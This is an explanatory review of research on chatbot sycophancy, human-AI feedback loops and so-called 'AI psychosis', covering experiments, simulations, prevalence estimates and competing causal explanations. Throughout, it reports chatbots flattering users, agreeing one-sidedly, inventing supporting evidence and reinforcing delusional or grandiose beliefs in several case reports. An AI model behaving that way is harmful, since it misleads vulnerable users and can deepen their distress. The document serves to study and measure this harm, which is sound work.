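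Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs when researchers design them to. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot can therefore influence users strongly without harming them, depending on what it argues for.

### From the user to the chatbot

Researchers can also write the user's message themselves, which lets them randomise the user's side of the loop. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote two opening messages for each of their 30 tasks, one leaning each way. Their ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the message leaned towards it, and the more sycophantic version was 66 points more likely.

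Over whole conversations, which averaged about nine messages, the differences were 29 and 59 points. This gives little sign that one-sidedness builds up, although nine messages may be too few for that. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more so than older ones.

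These tests show that a chatbot's replies depend on which side the user is on. They don't measure m in the linear loop, because the messages did not vary in how sure the user sounded.

### A full loop through training

The clearest experimental evidence of a full loop comes from a study without a chatbot, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

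The researchers then trained an image-classifying neural network on these answers, and it classified 65.3% of new arrays as more sad. Another 50 people did the task alone, then did 300 trials in which they answered, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They learned the network's bias and applied it to new faces. Before they saw the network's answer, they answered "more sad" on 56.3% of these trials on average, and on 61.4% in the last block, compared with 49.9% when working alone.

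As a control, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and participants who then saw these answers did not become significantly more biased. In two other groups of 50, the researchers misled participants about whose answers they were seeing. The table shows how many percentage points each group's bias rose above its baseline.

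| Source of the answers | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| The network | +6.4 | +3.9 |
| Other people | +2.5 | +0.9 (not significant) |

Both the network's answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to the increase. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a sycophantic reply had the same effect on people's sense of being in the right whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. People may defer more to an AI than to a person when making a rapid visual judgement, but not when judging a quarrel.

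These figures give a rough loop gain, which is the bias after one pass divided by the bias before it. The first group's bias of 3.1 points became 15.3 points in the network and 6.4 points in the people who used it, a gain of about 2. When the bias passed through other people instead of the network, it went from 3.1 points to 4.8 and then to 0.9, a gain of about 0.3. But Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing.

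The network amplified the bias because its training data were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every array as more sad, because the best strategy when the faces provide no clue is always to give the more common answer. A chatbot's sycophancy has different causes, so there is no reason to expect it to amplify bias by a similar amount.

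The network also gave one-word verdicts and did not respond to anything its users said. It learned from one group of people and influenced another, so the loop ran through retraining, as in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, rather than within a conversation.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 percentage points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, about 8% of the way to the algorithm's bias. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased algorithm influenced people as much as the accurate one, but they believed it had influenced them less.

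### What the experiments fix in the models

Together, the experiments limit the plausible values of c, the chatbot's effect on the user. It is clearly above zero when a chatbot selects which facts to present, or when an agreeing chatbot is compared with one that objects. For ordinary advice, added agreement changes users' certainty by close to zero compared with a neutral chatbot. Many models assume that a reply favouring the user's side always pushes the user further that way, but Conlon and Schwardmann's results are evidence against this.

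The experiments provide almost no information about s, the share of a change in belief that remains by the next turn or the next day. Without s, nobody can calculate the loop gain. For someone who started at 60%, the 5.4-point rise with ordinary GPT-5.1 in the number puzzle is 0.23 units of log-odds. Suppose this person has one such conversation a day about the same idea, and each adds another 0.23. They pass 99% on day 19 if nothing fades between conversations, but level off at about 70% if half of the accumulated gain fades overnight. A five-minute experiment would give the same result in both cases.

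A follow-up a week later would help to distinguish them, but researchers would have to wait until then to tell participants what the experiment was about. Mehta and colleagues estimated from chat logs how quickly influence fades, but they measured this in turns within a conversation and without random assignment.

Even a good estimate of s for a number puzzle might not apply to a consuming belief. Someone who gives up a guess about three numbers loses nothing and has no reason to go back to it the next morning. Someone who believes they have made a great discovery may think about it all day, look for more support and return to the chatbot with new arguments, so less of the belief fades between conversations. Allan Brooks spent some 300 hours on one idea in three weeks. Over the same period, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had at most 240 turns with a chatbot, spread over 12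 conversations with no memory carried over between them.

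## Can these models tell us how common or how severe the harm is?

In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot that invents flattering evidence in half its replies would eventually make about 31% of trusting users 99% sure of a falsehood. That figure measures simulated users' beliefs. To infer harm from it, we would have to know that real people become as sure as the simulated ones and that their certainty changes what they do or how they feel. For a claim about mental illness, we would also have to know that they become ill.

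### From expressed belief to illness

The table shows how much of this chain each kind of study covers.

| | Equations and Bayesian users | Language models as users | Chat logs | Experiments with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed belief | Follows from the assumed belief | Observed | Observed | Observed |
| Held conviction | Assumed | None to measure | Unknown | Self-rated |
| Action | Absent | Fictional | Only if the user mentions it | Small decisions and intentions |
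| Distress or illness | Absent | Fictional | Self-reported harm, no diagnoses | Ruled out on ethical grounds |

What people write to a chatbot can differ from what they believe, because they also write fiction, make jokes and test what it will say. The Stanford study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* revised its labelling tool many times to better distinguish role-play from sincere statements, but the tool still made mistakes.

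None of the models has a rule for who will act on a belief. Many people are certain of strange things and do nothing about them, but some do act. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin. The psychiatrist John Torous cites the case in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) as one in which a chatbot helped take a plan from idea to action.

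The models' calculations are even further removed from illness. The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user always responds to evidence, so it can be badly misled, but its beliefs never meet this definition. For example, a naive user that has just passed 99% certainty returns to 50% after 12 messages pointing the other way.

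Some harm doesn't involve false beliefs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when nothing in the conversation looks unsafe. If someone lost a job because they stayed up all night talking with a chatbot about gardening, a model that tracks only beliefs would count them as unharmed.

### What the available figures count

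AI companies have checked conversations for signs of trouble, and psychiatrists have searched medical records for mentions of chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. David Stephen reports in Irish Tech News that Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* gives the rate of severe "disempowerment", a broader category than delusion.

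The Danish study described in Aarhus University's *New research* used psychiatric notes. Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Three raters then read the notes of patients with psychosis and judged what part a chatbot had played.

| Source | Out of | Share | What the share counts |
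|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users active in a given week | 0.07% | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | Messages | 0.01% | The same |
| Anthropic and Toronto | Conversations | Under 0.1% | Severe disempowerment |
| Danish records | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.07% (38 people) | Notes compatible with harm from chatbot use |
| Vanderbilt records | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% (28 people) | Psychosis that raters linked to chatbot use |

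The two figures of 0.07% match by coincidence. OpenAI's figure covers anyone who used ChatGPT that week and seemed unwell, whatever the cause. The Danish figure covers people already in psychiatric care, and includes self-harm and eating disorders as well as delusions.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025, so OpenAI's percentage comes to roughly 490,000 people a week. But schizophrenia alone affects around 3 in every 1,000 people, and some of them use ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore find this many users with possible symptoms even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse.

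Detecting something so rare is also error-prone, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its system caught 80% of affected users and wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of the others, a total flag rate of 0.07% would mean that only about 0.025% of users were affected and about seven in ten flags were false. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

A rate per conversation is hard to convert into a rate per person. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is severely disempowering and every user has 500 conversations a year. If the disempowering conversations are spread randomly across users, 39% of users will have at least one that year. If they are all concentrated among users who have no other kind of conversation, only 0.1% will.

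The medical records almost certainly miss cases. Only 126 of the Danish patients, or 0.23%, had notes containing the chatbot-related terms the researchers examined, and many more must have used a chatbot. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, similarly notes that chatbot use won't appear in Vanderbilt's records if clinicians don't ask about it. Clinicians are also more likely to write down a problem than an uneventful use. Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that the Danish researchers found 32 cases in which a chatbot had eased a patient's loneliness.

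#### Why counting cases does not give a rate

The Human Line Project, the support organisation that supplied many of the Stanford group's logs, has collected stories from 22 countries. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the project's support group has about 400 members. Nobody knows how many other people had similar experiences but never heard of the group, still believe they made a discovery, or would rather not talk about it. Publicity could double the membership even if delusions became no more common.

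Counting only people who were harmed can also make ordinary behaviour look dangerous. Tech Policy Press notes that, of nine people interviewed after a delusional spiral, more than half had first used a chatbot for productivity and practical work. This would suggest that such use is risky only if a smaller share of all chatbot users began that way.

### Why a simulated rate cannot be multiplied by the number of users

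The spiral rate in a simulation applies only to people in the simulated situation, who have a belief at stake, discuss it for a hundred rounds and listen to nobody else. The table starts with a billion users, and each later row is a share of the people in the row above. It uses two sets of shares, both of which are guesses.

| | Low guess | People left | High guess | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
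| Bring a false, potentially consuming belief to a chatbot | 0.1% | 1 million | 5% | 50 million |
| Discuss it at great length | 1% | 10,000 | 20% | 10 million |
| Have no other source that they listen to | 10% | 1,000 | 50% | 5 million |
| Spiral, according to a simulation | 1% | 10 | 30% | 1.5 million |

The high estimate is 150,000 times the low one. The simulated rate accounts for a factor of 30, and the three rows that can't come from a simulation account for a factor of 5,000. Even a perfect simulation would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

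Measuring each share separately wouldn't be enough either, because the same people may fall into several rows. If 10% of people with such a belief discuss it at great length and 10% have no other source, both could be true of 1% of them or of 10%. Isolated people probably talk to chatbots more, so assuming the two are unrelated would make the estimate too low. The last row also counts people who are very sure of something false, and only some of them would come to harm.

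### Four explanations for the same cases

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot for weeks and then arrives at a hospital with a delusion. The chatbot may have amplified the delusion, but three other explanations would also fit.

| Explanation | Order of events | If the chatbot had objected |
|---|---|---|
| Illness was already under way | Early symptoms come before the intense conversations | Much the same illness |
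| Technology supplied only the content | Any order; the person may not even use a chatbot | The same illness, perhaps with another theme |
| Heavy use was a symptom | Use surges after symptoms begin | The same illness, perhaps with another outlet |
| The two amplified each other | Conviction rises after replies that agree | A weaker or shorter delusion, or none |

#### Illness already under way

Torous, who specialises in treating psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came. He thinks chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis in people who wouldn't otherwise have developed it. He argues that if someone in the early stages of schizophrenia decides a chatbot has supernatural powers, taking away the chatbot probably won't stop the schizophrenia.

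The Vanderbilt ratings are mostly consistent with this view. The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new ones in only three. Although 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, the raters thought the chatbot had set off the illness in at most three of those 17. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, said in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) that people in a first episode are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

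Coincidence will also produce many cases that look like harm from a chatbot. If 30 in every 100,000 people develop a first psychosis each year, 700 million ChatGPT users would include 210,000 new cases a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A rise in diagnoses wouldn't prove that chatbots were the cause, because the rate can rise for other reasons. The University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* describes an increase among people born in the 1980s and 1990s that researchers can't yet explain.

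*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and came to believe that his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported his beliefs, and he contacted several politicians. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard sees the case as support for the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first manic episode often occurs in a person's twenties, and the man received treatment as well as a break from his routine, so his recovery doesn't show what caused the illness.

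#### Technology as the content of a delusion

As early as 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Later patients had similar delusions about radio, television and the internet. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, regard the chatbot cases as a familiar illness in a contemporary form, but add that a system that responds to the user may change the risk.

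The best evidence for this explanation is another group of 28 Vanderbilt patients, who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. Technology can clearly supply the theme of a delusion without any conversation. However, only 29% of this group were having a first episode, compared with 61% of the patients whose psychosis the raters linked to chatbot use. If chatbots contributed only the theme, something else would have to explain that difference. It could be age, since younger patients are more likely both to be in a first episode and to use a chatbot.

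Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist quoted by the Pulitzer Center, accepts that people have long had delusions about machines but thinks they may now be having them with machines. Unlike a television, a chatbot can adapt to a person's suspicions. Whether that matters depends on how the chatbot's replies affect the patient, and we can't learn that from the theme of the delusion.

#### Heavy use as a symptom

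Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, talk fast and have a flood of ideas. They may turn to a chatbot when everyone else is asleep, so intense use could be an early sign of the illness rather than its cause.

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. People with elevated scores on a psychosis-risk questionnaire were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. Among those who had, 22% of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Depending on the question, 13% to 31% of the higher-risk users reported interactions related to delusions.

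Those percentages are far higher than the ones from medical records, partly because the questionnaire is only a screening tool. It put 28% of the sample in the higher-risk group, and most of those people will probably never have a psychotic episode. The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether early symptoms lead to heavy use or heavy use leads to symptoms.

Heavy chatbot use might also cause illness without amplifying any belief. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports new-onset psychosis in a 26-year-old woman. She had been going without sleep when she asked a chatbot about digitally resurrecting her dead brother, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Torous says that staying up all night and avoiding other people can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.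 A chatbot that argued with such a person all night might do as much harm as one that agreed. None of the loop models includes sleep, so they can't separate the effects of lost sleep from those of amplification.

#### Mutual amplification

This is the hypothesis of Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. The Vanderbilt raters gave the "amplifier" label to 64% of cases, but this doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because they inferred the label from clinicians' notes using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. Even when the notes record that a patient grew more convinced while a chatbot agreed, we can't tell from them what would have happened if it had disagreed.

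Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a particularly sycophantic model, in May 2024. If cases had arrived at a steady rate throughout the study, about 16 would have fallen in that period. GPT-4o may have contributed to the difference, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun hearing about AI psychosis and recording it.

The absence of a wave of cases, which Torous noted, is compatible with all this. The Vanderbilt cases average one every six weeks at a large medical centre, so a psychiatrist elsewhere could easily see none. The explanations can also all be true at once. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from 2026, finds that the evidence can suggest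 mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That seems right for the published cases, although chatbots could still have a considerable effect on a small number of people.

### What models can do without prevalence data

A model can show that a mechanism is possible, which matters when people assume it isn't. For instance, Chandra and colleagues' result about rational users would hold even if no real person had ever spiralled, so it isn't evidence of how common spiralling is.

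Comparing chatbot designs doesn't require prevalence data either. OpenAI tested its October 2025 version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. An automated grader judged 92% of its replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, so the 27% doesn't measure how the older version usually behaved, but the newer one did much better on the same test. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is somewhat uncertain.

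OpenAI also estimates that unacceptable replies in real mental health conversations fell by 65%, but the harm may have fallen by more or less than that. In Chandra and colleagues' model, cutting a chatbot's rate of flattery by 65%, from 50% to 17.5%, would reduce the share of naive users who ever become falsely certain by more than 70%, from 31% to less than 9%. For users who suspect flattery, a similar cut could backfire. They can easily detect flattery at a rate of 80%, so lowering the rate to 28% would mislead more of them.

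Researchers could test this last result with real people. They could warn participants that a chatbot may be flattering them, vary how often it does so, and measure whether moderate flattery misleads them about some harmless question more than constant flattery does. If it doesn't, the simulated wary user is a poor guide to how real wary users behave.

Other predictions could separate the rival explanations. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) proposes following people over time to see whether symptoms rise with exposure to AI. The paper uses "AI psychosis" only as a description, not as a diagnosis. If belief amplification is responsible, an hour with an agreeable chatbot should do more harm than an hour with a sceptical one. If lost sleep is responsible, the time of night should matter more than whether the chatbot is agreeable.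 If heavy use is only a symptom, changes in sleep or mood should come before the increase in messages. Dated chat logs combined with sleep records could test all three predictions if the records begin before anyone becomes ill.

### The experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and count how many developed psychosis. Suppose that 30 in 100,000 people ordinarily develop a first psychosis in a year and that the sycophantic chatbot doubles the rate. The experiment would need to follow about 78,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, and the sycophantic chatbot would cause about 24 additional cases of psychosis. A trial of people at high risk could be smaller, but the chatbot would be most likely to harm those people.

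Researchers can avoid deliberately causing harm by studying cases that occur anyway. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* outlines Østergaard's proposed programme, which starts with clinicians writing up cases with their patients' consent. Hudon and Stip suggest a reporting system like the one for the side effects of medicines. The Stanford group asks companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline conversations that led to no reported harm. Those conversations would help with the missing denominator by showing how often a worrying conversation leads to no reported harm.

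A company could also give a less sycophantic version to a random selection of users a few weeks before everyone else, without knowingly giving anyone a worse chatbot than they already had. With OpenAI's weekly measure, about a million users in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 0.07% to 0.06%, and ChatGPT has hundreds of times that many. The measure would still depend on what people type. Some users might stop confiding in a chatbot that challenges them, or take their theory to a competitor, and the company would record either as an improvement. To find out whether fewer people had become ill, researchers would need to follow a sample of both groups outside the chat, with their consent.
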